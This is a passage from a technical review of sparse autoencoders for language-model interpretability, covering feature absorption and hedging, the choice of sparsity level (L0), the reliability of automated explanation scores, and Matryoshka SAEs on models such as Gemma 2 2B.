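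Scores for individual latents are especially unstable. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same text, only 18% of the variance in detection scores on Pythia, and 7% on Apertus, came from stable differences between latents. Averages varied less. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. So the overall rise in explanation scores as L0 falls is more trustworthy than a ranking of latents within one SAE.

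The average can also hide a large difference in absorption. On Gemma 2 2B, the sparsest ReLU SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained has about twice the absorption of their BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 81, but their explanation scores are too close to tell apart.

### Controls with random networks

If explanation scores reflected what a language model has learned, they should be lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs with an L0 of 32 on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, compared each trained model with versions with random weights, and used fuzzing to score 100 latents per SAE.

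The scores for trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. A further control fed a trained model fresh random noise every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation, and scores fell nearly to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model, so the scores do not always fail this test.

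Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve structure already present in text. Latents from the random networks tended to fire on one token or a few, whereas those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A latent that tracks a single word can therefore score well without representing a general concept.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. Each decoder column in their "soft-frozen" SAE had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They scored 200 latents per SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 active and 50 inactive sequences for each latent. At an L0 of 160, the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE had an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary one.

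This control is weaker than it may appear. The encoder trained freely, and a decoder column with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, far more than latent 1085's 0.12 component for "starts with S". When the researchers froze a random encoder and trained only the decoder and the firing thresholds, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The explanation scores also come from a single training run. The experiment shows that explanation scores depend little on exact decoder directions, which provide half of the evidence for absorption.

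Chen found that a rule can score well on some explanation tests without using the description. In fuzzing tests on the public site Neuronpedia, inactive examples had more marked tokens than active ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9. A rule using only the number of marks on the inactive examples reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive examples) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that were given the descriptions. SAEBench doesn't have this particular problem because its test sequences are unmarked, and Chen did not show that any published ranking of SAEs is wrong.

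### Tests that look for missed cases

The most direct alternative measures sensitivity, the share of similar texts on which a latent fires. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 activating examples for each latent, without a description of the latent, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. They counted how many of the ten activated the latent. If the new texts cover a concept evenly, a latent that misses 30% of its cases has an expected sensitivity of 0.70, a loss of 0.30, compared with a loss of 0.011 in its explanation score.

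They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents and an L0 of 107. Of the 1,347 latents with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts does not explain these failures, because human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

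Sensitivity also changes with SAE width and L0 as expected if absorption lowers it. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. At a fixed width, it was higher when L0 was higher. These averages exclude rare latents and those that needed a long context, which made up 79% of the sample at a width of a million.

Tian and colleagues treat absorption as one cause of low sensitivity, but their test does not identify the cause. To confirm absorption, someone would have to check whether another latent carried the general direction on the texts where the tested latent did not fire. The test can also miss small gaps. Ten new texts with S words would probably not include "short", and the model that writes them is given only examples on which latent 6510 fired.

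Other tests generate text from the description. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a latent that Neuronpedia described as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that description never activated it. The latent responded to the Dart programming language, so the description was probably too broad. An absorbed latent would fail in a similar way, so a failed test alone doesn't show which problem caused it. These tests also have the opposite bias from SAEBench. If someone described a "starts with S" latent as "the word 'sun'", every generated text could activate it, and the description would look perfect despite being too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on generated text alone.

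Purity, one of the scores that van der Ben and colleagues tested, uses natural text. A language model labels which passages contain the concept, and the score depends on whether those passages activate the latent most strongly. A passage that contains the concept but leaves the latent inactive should lower the score. But the random draw of examples accounted for more than 60% of the variance on both models, so a single purity score is weak evidence that a latent misses some passages containing the concept.

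*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that proposes competing descriptions of a latent and tests them with targeted prompts. Given enough words that start with S, such a system could discover that latent 6510 does not activate on "short". But if it then changed the description to "words that start with S, except 'short'", the explanation score would improve while the latent stayed the same. A test for absorption has to keep the concept fixed and count each exception as an error by the latent.

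## Can an SAE be too sparse to learn the right features?

Absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction intact and changes only where the latent fires. An SAE can also learn a wrong direction by mixing parts of other features into a latent, which is called feature hedging. This happens when the SAE has too few latents, or too few active ones, to represent correlated features separately. In toy models, an SAE that is too sparse learns wrong directions and reconstructs better with them than it could with the right ones. SAEs trained on language models show signs of the same problem, but nobody has shown that a language model has one correct L0.

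### One latent for two features

The simplest example in *Feature Hedging* is an SAE with a single latent, trained on two features at right angles. The main feature fires on 25% of inputs. Ideally, the latent would track it and ignore the other feature. Whether that happens depends on how the two features occur together:

| Relation | Other feature fires when the main one does | Other feature fires when the main one doesn't | Its share in the latent |
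|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | none |
| Hierarchical | 20% | never | positive |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | positive, if the sparsity penalty is low |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | negative |

In the hierarchical case, the child's component in the latent is about a quarter of the parent's, in both the encoder row and the decoder column. Reconstruction error explains this. Suppose the encoder and decoder share one direction, at an angle θ from the parent towards the child, and ignore the constant offsets. With A again the probability that the parent occurs alone and B the probability that both occur, the expected squared error is

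A sin²θ + B(1 − sin 2θ)

For a small θ, tilting the latent adds about Aθ² to the error on inputs with the parent alone and removes about 2Bθ from the error on inputs with both. The reduction is larger than the increase when θ is small enough, so a slight tilt always lowers the total error if the child ever occurs. The error is lowest where tan 2θ = 2B/A. In this experiment A is 0.20 and B is 0.05, which gives an angle of about 13° and a child component 0.24 times the parent's, close to the measured quarter. This tilt lowers the error from 0.050 to 0.038.

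A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the child never occurs without the parent and the tilted latent therefore fires no more often than a clean one. A negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often either. The penalty helps only with positive correlation, where the tilted latent also fires when the other feature occurs alone. In that case, hedging appeared with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and disappeared at 0.1.

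With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both features whether they were positively or negatively correlated, so the missing latent must have caused the mixing.

When the features are independent, the latent is clean, but the decoder's constant offset contains the other feature at a strength of 0.2, exactly that feature's firing probability. Because the offset already supplies the feature's average, including the feature in the latent helps only if the feature fires more or less often than usual when the latent fires.

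### Hedging and absorption compared

The number of latents determines which failure occurs for a parent and child feature. The SAE hedges if the pair has one latent, but if each feature has its own, the child's latent can absorb the parent.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | pressure for sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | hierarchy | any correlation |
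| Features with their own latent | both | only one |
| Parent latent's encoder row | gains a negative part of the child | gains a positive part of the child |
| Parent latent's decoder column | unchanged | gains the same positive part |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | worse | better |

Narrowing the dictionary therefore doesn't fix absorption. It removes the specialized latents that do the absorbing, but the features that lose their latents get mixed into the remaining latents.

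Zhang and colleagues checked for hedging in Pythia-160m by comparing the encoder and decoder directions of the most frequent top latent in each of 50 concept families. The mean cosine similarity was 0.94, and they concluded that hedging did not explain their results. But hedging changes both directions in the same way (see the encoder and decoder rows of the table), so a badly hedged latent could also score near 1. The high similarity is better evidence against heavy absorption in those latents.

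### How much hedging is there in Gemma 2 2B?

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so *Feature Hedging* measures hedging indirectly. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent, giving that feature a latent should draw the part out. The procedure is:

1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens and make a copy with 64 extra latents.
2. Train both versions on the same further 250 million tokens.
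3. For each original latent, take the difference between its decoder columns in the two versions, and measure how much of the difference lies in the space spanned by the 64 new columns.
4. Subtract the amount that lies in the space spanned by 64 random directions, and average over the original latents.

The result is the hedging degree. A value above zero means more hedging than chance would produce. The measure uses the decoder because absorption does not change the parent's decoder column.

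For example, when the researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, it learned to fire on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages mainly use for such links.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging degree depends strongly on width. It is far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, and it is still above zero at 65,536, the widest tested. BatchTopK SAEs also show more hedging at very low L0, but varying L0 from about 5 to 200 has a much smaller effect than varying width.

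The test is poorly suited to detecting hedging caused by sparsity, even though its result seems to suggest that sparsity is a minor cause. It measures what changes when an SAE gets more latents. A BatchTopK SAE limited to 25 active latents per token has the same limit after the researchers add 64 latents, so any mixing caused by the limit can remain in both versions. Measuring that mixing requires changing L0 and examining the latents' directions.

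### The correct dictionary reconstructs worse

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Sparse but Wrong*, published at the machine learning conference ICML, using toy models with as many latents as features. Such an SAE has enough latents to give each feature its own, so any mixing must have another cause. They call the average number of features present in an input the true L0.

Their smallest model has five features that each fire on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature is correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. When they started an SAE from this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from the solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the feature correlated with them. This component had the same sign as the correlation and was absent when there was no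 correlation.

Negative components may be the larger problem in practice, because most concepts in language rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry with a negative "Harry Potter" component.

The larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. They compared three settings:

- **L0 of 5:** every latent mixes several features, and the latents for common features are the worst affected.
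- **L0 of 11:** the SAE learns all 50 features.
- **L0 of 18:** some latents mix features, but many are still correct.

They also built an SAE by hand from the 50 true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE with the mixed latents had an error of 2.73, or 44% less. The trained SAE had the lower error at every L0 below 11. Anyone comparing the two on the sparsity–fidelity frontier would therefore reject the correct dictionary, even at an L0 of 1, where the trained latents barely resemble the true features.

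The handmade SAE does badly at an L0 of 5 because it has to drop about six of the features in a typical input. At an L0 of 11 it no longer has to drop them, and the trained SAE learns the same dictionary. The counterexample therefore applies to comparisons below the true L0. It still matters in practice because nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, and published frontiers usually extend to very sparse SAEs.

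### What the theorems prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two results about SAEs with tied weights, no constant offsets and features at right angles. In one, two features sometimes occur together, and the SAE has two latents but only one can fire at a time. A dictionary with one latent per feature then doesn't minimise the expected error.

In their worked example, one feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. The clean dictionary has an error of 0.4. Mixing the two features 3 to 2 in one latent lowers the error to about 0.154.

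The proof covers only dictionaries in which one latent mixes features and the other stays clean, which excludes the best dictionary. In this example, the two features are a parent and child because one never occurs without the other. An SAE with one latent for the parent and another for the sum of both features would have no error, because every input would match one of the two latents. The parent latent would be inactive whenever the child was present, as in absorption. Allowing too few active latents can produce either failure, depending on how the features are related.

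The other theorem covers a TopK SAE and any number of features. If some inputs contain more than k features, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. The argument is similar to the one for a single latent. On an input where latent i fires and feature j is present but left out, turning latent i slightly towards feature j recovers some of feature j, and this gain is proportional to the size of the turn. The added error on other inputs grows only with the square of the turn, so a small enough turn always reduces the total error. This explains why the SAE that started from the correct solution moved away from it.

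The theorem doesn't fully match the experiments. It requires only that the features sometimes occur together, and the turn it describes is always towards the missing feature. But the trained SAEs showed no mixing for independent features and negative mixing for negatively correlated ones. The difference probably arises because the SAEs in the experiments had a constant offset. Once the offset supplies each feature's average, the latents have only departures from that average left to reconstruct. When one feature is active, the other's departure has, on average, the same sign as their correlation.

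### Too high is easier to repair

If L0 is above the true value, an SAE can reconstruct its inputs perfectly in many ways, and the reconstruction error does not distinguish the correct one. The LessWrong post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a toy model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. An L0 of 6 damaged the latents slightly, and an L0 of 8 broke most of them. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed the shared feature into every other latent.

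Errors from a high L0 are easier to undo than errors from a low L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature model while gradually moving L0 to the correct value of 11. An SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features. One that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end, although its L0 had been correct for the last 5,000 of 30,000 steps. Training at a low L0 favors mixed latents, and the SAE can get stuck with them even after L0 rises. In practice, it is therefore better to approach a target L0 from above.

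The LessWrong post also reports training an SAE with two error terms, one computed with 4 active latents and the other with 8. With equal weights, some hedging remained. With 20 times as much weight on the denser term, the SAE recovered all 20 features, even though neither term used the true L0. The post attributes this to the sparse term ruling out the degenerate solutions that a high L0 allows, while the dense term discourages hedging.

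### Looking for the elbow

A language model comes without a list of true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that needs only the decoder. It is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder columns:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

c_dec is zero when each latent contains only one feature and the features are at right angles. It rises when two latents both contain some of a third feature, because their cosine similarity is then γ₁γ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the components of that feature in each latent. In the 50-feature toy model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the researchers used only 40 dimensions, which made the features overlap.

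They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. For each L0, they also measured k-sparse probing performance on more than 100 classification tasks. Llama's c_dec curve has a clear minimum, like the toy model's. Gemma's curve rises sharply at low L0 but is nearly flat over a wide range above that, with its lowest point somewhere in the flat part. Both curves have an elbow at an L0 of around 200, just before c_dec jumps as L0 falls. Sparse probing performance also peaks there.

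That agreement is the best evidence that the toy results carry over to language models, because probing uses human labels and c_dec uses none. The evidence would be stronger if the probing peak had matched the minimum of c_dec, which the toy model gave a reason to look for, but on Gemma the elbow matches better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the curves can have broad minima and that the match with probing is imperfect at high L0. They recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low, especially where no labelled tasks exist, such as for models trained on biological data.

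Hedging and absorption should both increase c_dec at low L0, so a rise in c_dec doesn't identify hedging as the cause. In the absorption toy model, the child latent's decoder column has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's, and several children that absorb the same parent also resemble each other. The ambiguity hardly matters for choosing L0, since either failure is a reason to raise L0, but the curve can't show how much of the damage comes from hedging.

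### Are most SAEs in use too sparse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that an SAE can be too sparse to learn the right features. They collected the L0 of every SAE listed in both Neuronpedia and SAELens, a software library for training SAEs, when SAELens reported a value. Most were below 100. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate that the correct L0 is about 200 to 250.

The survey shows that low L0 values are common. Comparing them all with 200 is harder to justify, because the listed SAEs come from different models, layers and widths, while the elbows come from a few layers of two small models. Width matters in particular. When the researchers trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature toy model, the cleanest latents appeared near an L0 of 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features present in an input. A narrow SAE on the list could therefore have a correct L0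 well below 200.

The recommended L0 also depends on how one uses the latents. The probing tests at layer 12 used 16 latents at a time. Chanin and colleagues used only the best latent for each letter in the first-letter task, and F1 peaked at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the same half of Gemma 2 2B. A probe with 16 latents can use the others to correct one latent's false positives, but a person who relies on one latent can't. The two results come from different SAEs and concepts, but they make it doubtful that an L0 of 200 is best for every purpose.

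Other researchers have since found independent evidence that tight sparsity does damage. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They tracked how well a single latent identified words starting with "a". This table gives the share of words with each prefix on which the chosen latent fired in two of the SAEs, both with k = 32:

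| Width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" | "ah" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.962 | 0.877 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| 2,048 | 0.236 | 0.339 | 0.388 | 1.000 |

In the wider SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of the missing words, and each had a sizeable component of the general "a" direction. This is the pattern of absorption, although Peng and colleagues call it splitting.

The general latent recovered in the widest SAEs. Peng and colleagues had predicted this from a theory in which larger dictionaries learn more of a fixed set of features. But they had also raised k with width, to 128 for the two largest SAEs, so either change could have caused the recovery. When they gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too much sparsity.

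They prove that a good enough dictionary recovers both parent and child features if those features are common enough and the sparsity limit matches the data. The proof allows a child to be stronger than its parent, in which case absorption causes reconstruction error, as in the earlier toy model where the parent's strength varied. In the hierarchy where both always have the same strength, absorption causes no such error, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

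In the BatchTopK SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, doubling L0 to about 160 reduced absorption but also lowered the explanation score. A researcher who chose L0 by that score would therefore move away from the elbow.

### Is there one correct L0?

The LessWrong post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, which accompanies *Sparse but Wrong*, takes the strongest position, that the only valid L0 is the true L0 of the data. This is well supported in a toy model with one latent per feature, but several findings make it hard to apply to a language model.

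The correct L0 can differ between latents in the same SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected Gemma activations onto the decoder columns of SAEs with different L0s. Latents that mix many features should have large projections on arbitrary inputs, so their projections should be spread widely around zero. The distribution was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750, the centre was narrower still, but a separate group of large projections appeared. They suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, where each latent has its own threshold, lost less probing accuracy than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, which fits this explanation.

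The correct L0 also becomes a compromise if the SAE has too few latents. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much larger synthetic test with 16,384 features, including hierarchies and correlations, and a true L0 of 34. They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents to match the shortage expected in language models. An L0 of about 25 suited most SAE designs. Between 15 and 45, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, as in the first-letter task. No setting produced nearly perfect latents, and the best mean F1 was about 0.88, whereas probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

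An SAE can fail to learn the right features even with enough latents and the true L0. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active, and matched the width and L0 of their SAEs to the data. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. However, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. With 32 features per dimension, the features overlap much more than in the 50-feature model, which probably makes the task harder.

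An SAE that is too dense can fail just as completely. In the synthetic experiments of *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), the SAEs had about ten times as many active latents as the data had active features. Their reconstruction error was close to the minimum, but they matched only 0.42% of the features across 200 runs. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't rule out an L0 that is too low or too high.

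Methods that choose L0 automatically don't produce a consistent value either. One method assumes that features are as close to perpendicular to each other as possible and adds latents until their combined length matches the activation's. In the comparison in *ClasSAE* (2026), an SAE using this method had an L0 of about 1,184, while the researchers had set most of the other designs to about 380. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 during training to minimise c_dec. This worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because c_dec responds slowly to changes in L0 and is nearly flat just above the correct value.

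The idea of a true L0 also assumes that activations are sums of a few separate features. Dorrell drops this assumption and asks which dictionaries are optimal for whatever data the model produces. Such a theory can describe what an SAE learns at each sparsity level, but it doesn't define a true L0 to aim for. The best L0 might then depend on the task. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) used a small SAE with 128 latents to correct estimates of cause and effect for information hidden in text. It found that fewer active latents generally made the estimates more accurate, but more active latents made their confidence intervals more reliable.

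Raising L0 to the elbow may not fix absorption, even if it fixes hedging. On Gemma 2 2B, the ReLU SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained with an L0 of 220, close to the elbow, still had an absorption score of 0.503. In the discussion under *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, the post's author expects a correct L0 to always help with both problems, whereas a wider dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption much worse. The toy models behind the true-L0 argument can't test this, because they contain correlated features but no strict hierarchies, and the post's author varied the strength of the features specifically to keep absorption out.

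## Do Matryoshka SAEs escape the trade-off?

Matryoshka SAEs partly escape the trade-off. On Gemma 2 2B, they show about a tenth of the first-letter absorption of comparable BatchTopK SAEs, with similar explanation scores and slightly worse reconstruction. The advantage is smaller or absent at high L0, in narrow dictionaries and on small language models. The nesting that reduces absorption also encourages feature hedging.

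### The nested loss

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE. The difference is that its latents have a fixed order, and the first few must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. Bussmann and colleagues use the loss

L(x) = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + αL_aux

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over several values of m. The last term is a standard addition that keeps latents from dying. Their largest SAEs use five values of m: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. One of the first 2,048 latents contributes to all five reconstructions, but a latent in the last group contributes only to the fifth. Early latents therefore reduce the loss most if they represent general concepts, and later ones can specialise.

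Nabeshima (2024), in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arrived at the same idea independently, but chose the values of m at random. Each training batch uses ten values, one of which is always the full dictionary size. With fixed groups, a parent and a child in the same group always appear together, so the nesting does nothing to prevent absorption between them. A random cut can fall between any two latents, but it rarely separates those that are close together in the order. Nabeshima suspects that absorption can therefore still occur when the child is about as common as the parent without the child. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that random and fixed groups performed similarly, with fixed groups slightly ahead on two scores.

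### Why a silent parent latent becomes expensive

The earlier calculation with one parent p and one child c extends to this loss. As before, δ is the share of the parent direction that the child latent takes over. Suppose the inner group contains only the parent latent and the full SAE contains both.

The full SAE still reconstructs every input exactly, whatever δ is. The inner group doesn't. When both features are present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ, which leaves c + δp unexplained. The squared error is

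1 + δ²

The 1 comes from the child, which has no latent in the inner group. The δ² is the penalty for absorption, which is 0 if the parent latent fires fully and 1 if it does not fire.

If an L1 penalty λ applies to both the inner group and the full SAE, the part of the expected loss that depends on δ is

B(δ² − 2λδ)

where B is again the probability that both features occur. This is lowest at δ = λ. In an ordinary SAE the best δ was 1 for any positive penalty, but here a λ of 0.1 gives a δ of only 0.1. The calculation assumes the same restricted weights as before, so it leaves out hedging. It does suggest that nesting removes most absorption without breaking the link to sparsity, since δ still grows with λ.

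A BatchTopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but a similar comparison applies. When a parent latent doesn't fire on a child input, it frees a slot for another latent but adds one unit of squared error to every reconstruction that includes the parent latent and not the child's. The freed slot reduces error more when fewer latents can fire, so absorption could still lower the total loss for some parent-child pairs at a very low L0.

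The nested losses apply to the inner groups whether or not the later latents fire. In the comments under *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), a reader proposed a gentler version that would apply these losses only to the latents active on each input. The reply was that this might fail, because once a "starts with E" latent has stopped firing on "elephant", it is no longer among the active latents there, and the losses would not penalize it for failing to fire.

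For the same reason, pruning a trained SAE cannot replace nested training. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compares Matryoshka SAEs with small dictionaries pruned from an ordinary SAE. Pruning can produce dictionaries of several sizes from one training run, but a parent latent that has learned not to fire on "short" will still not fire on it after pruning.

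### The tree of features

Bussmann and colleagues tested the nested loss on synthetic data with 20 features arranged in a tree. A child feature could occur only if its parent did, and each link in the tree had its own probability. They trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents.

The standard SAE showed the usual absorption pattern. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents fired whenever their features were present, and the decoder columns matched the true features apart from small leftover overlaps.

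Training held L0 near its true value of 1.23, so the experiment doesn't show what nesting does when an SAE is too sparse. In a similar toy model, Nabeshima found that the Matryoshka SAE learned the true features on most runs, but sometimes a few latents, most often just one, got stuck in a bad state. Nabeshima also noticed that parent latents fired slightly more strongly when their children were present, which is the opposite of absorption and an early sign of hedging.

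### "Female words" in children's stories

The clearest language-model example comes from a four-layer network trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Nabeshima first trained ordinary SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents to see how concepts change as the dictionary grows.

In the SAE with 300 latents, latent 65 fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. The SAE with 1,000 latents has a very similar latent, but it often fails to fire on "Lily" and "Sue" because separate latents for those names have absorbed them. The latent for "Lily" also fires on "Lilly", "Lila" and "Luna". In an ordinary SAE with 25,000 latents, the general latent has split into narrower ones, and the closest match to the original fires only on variants of "she".

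A Matryoshka SAE with the same width and an L0 of 30 kept a general latent, whose activations had a 0.98 correlation with those of the original. It also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

Nabeshima repeated the comparison for every latent in the small SAEs by finding its best match in each large SAE. On average, Matryoshka SAEs gave better matches at most places in the network, at least for latents from the smaller reference SAEs. The exceptions were the input to the first layer and the output of its attention block. Nabeshima still found some apparent cases of absorption in the Matryoshka SAEs, although they seemed rarer.

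This comparison uses the latents of small SAEs as the standard. Small SAEs have little absorption but a lot of hedging, so a large SAE could score well partly by reproducing their mixed latents. The "female words" case is more convincing because anyone can check which words the latent misses.

### Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40

Bussmann and colleagues then trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings as the SAEBench suite. These are the results with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

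| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Main latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The difference in splitting does not explain the difference in absorption. With three main latents per letter to the Matryoshka SAE's one, the BatchTopK SAE has more chances to avoid a miss on each token.

Explanation scores were about the same for the two designs. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda reported scores between 0.84 and 0.88 for all the SAEs in their earlier forum post, which used a different layer and 36,864 latents. The early Matryoshka groups scored slightly higher than BatchTopK SAEs of the same size, and the later groups slightly lower, but Bussmann and colleagues warn that these differences may be noise. If the differences are real, averaging over the whole dictionary hides them.

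Lowering L0 within an ordinary design usually raises both the explanation score and absorption. Here, changing the loss at a fixed L0 cut absorption tenfold and left the explanation score roughly unchanged. The conflict between the two scores is therefore not inevitable, at least for first letters on this model. The explanation scores alone would also have revealed little of the difference in absorption.

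### What the nesting costs

Unexplained variance rises from 28% to 30%. Some loss is expected, because absorption reduces the number of active latents an SAE needs, and an SAE that gives it up has fewer left for everything else. On TinyStories, Nabeshima found that Matryoshka SAEs often reconstructed about as well as ordinary SAEs 40% of their size.

The effect on the language model's predictions is smaller. Bussmann and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and found comparable prediction losses for the two designs, especially at higher L0. They suggest that Matryoshka latents may capture more of what the model uses, even though they reconstruct the raw activations less accurately.

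General latents make up most of the latents active on a typical token. In the forum post's SAE with 36,864 latents, an average of 32 were active per token, 22 of them from the first 2,304. Only about 3 came from the last 18,432, which are half of the dictionary.

Computing five reconstructions instead of one also increased training time by about 50%. With three groups instead of five, the SAE recovered more of the model's loss but did worse on absorption and on spurious correlation removal (SCR), a test that ablates a few latents to remove a classifier's bias. With ten groups, absorption improved slightly, but loss recovered and explanation scores fell significantly. The number of groups therefore determines how closely the SAE resembles an ordinary one.

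### Which absorption metric?

Bussmann and colleagues obtained the figures of 0.05 and 0.49 with SAEBench's tests, which use projection rather than ablation and so do not show whether Gemma's answer depends on an absorbing latent.

SAEBench has more than one projection measure, and the paper doesn't name the one it used. The December 2024 version, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it, measures the share of tokens that are absorbed. A token counts as absorbed if the main latents miss it and one other latent both has a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and supplies at least 40% of the activation's projection. The later score also counts partial and shared absorption.

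The paper most likely uses the rule with a single absorbing latent, since it reports an "absorption rate" and describes first letters being absorbed into specific latents aligned with one token. The forum post describes the single-latent rule and gives rates of about 0.03 for Matryoshka and 0.29 for BatchTopK at its largest width.

On this reading, a single other latent replaced the main ones on about half of the tokens in the BatchTopK SAE and on one in twenty in the Matryoshka SAE. The rule would miss absorption spread over several latents, so a Matryoshka SAE could in principle score well by spreading it that way. That doesn't seem to be happening, since the broader score was also close to zero in the Matryoshka SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma. A comparison using ablation is still missing. On first letters, Dvořák's projection measure gave rates about twenty times as high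 as the ablation metric, so 0.49 shouldn't be read as the share of tokens on which absorption affects the model's answer.

### Does absorption still rise as L0 falls?

Matryoshka SAEs start with much less absorption than other designs, and their absorption probably rises much less at low L0, though it may still rise. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with an L0 of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, and report that the reduction in absorption held across sparsity levels. In Ghosh and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma, absorption stayed near zero as the target L0 fell from 160 to 80.

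One of Bussmann and colleagues' variations suggests that the sparsest standard Matryoshka SAEs still have some absorption. In these SAEs, the errors of the larger groups also influence the latents in the smaller ones. Blocking this influence improved absorption scores at low L0. The derivation above also suggests that some absorption remains, because the best δ was small but grew with the sparsity penalty.

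### Where the advantage holds

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs. With 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs performed best on five of eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing and three tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts (SCR, RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation, or TPP).

Of these five wins, the evidence is strongest for absorption and SCR, where hierarchical SAEs led by 30% to 40%, and weaker for sparse probing and TPP. In their online summary of the results, Karvonen and colleagues describe Matryoshka SAEs as only "near best" on sparse probing, where all the designs score within a narrow range. TPP is noisy, as Chanin's repeated runs showed.

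Matryoshka SAEs often stop outperforming other SAEs above an L0 of 200. ReLU SAEs in this range had the best sparse probing scores of all. This fits the idea that nesting mainly repairs damage caused by sparsity, since an ordinary SAE with many active latents has less of it. *Sparse but Wrong* puts the right L0 for this layer at about 200 to 250, where the benefit of nesting is therefore limited.

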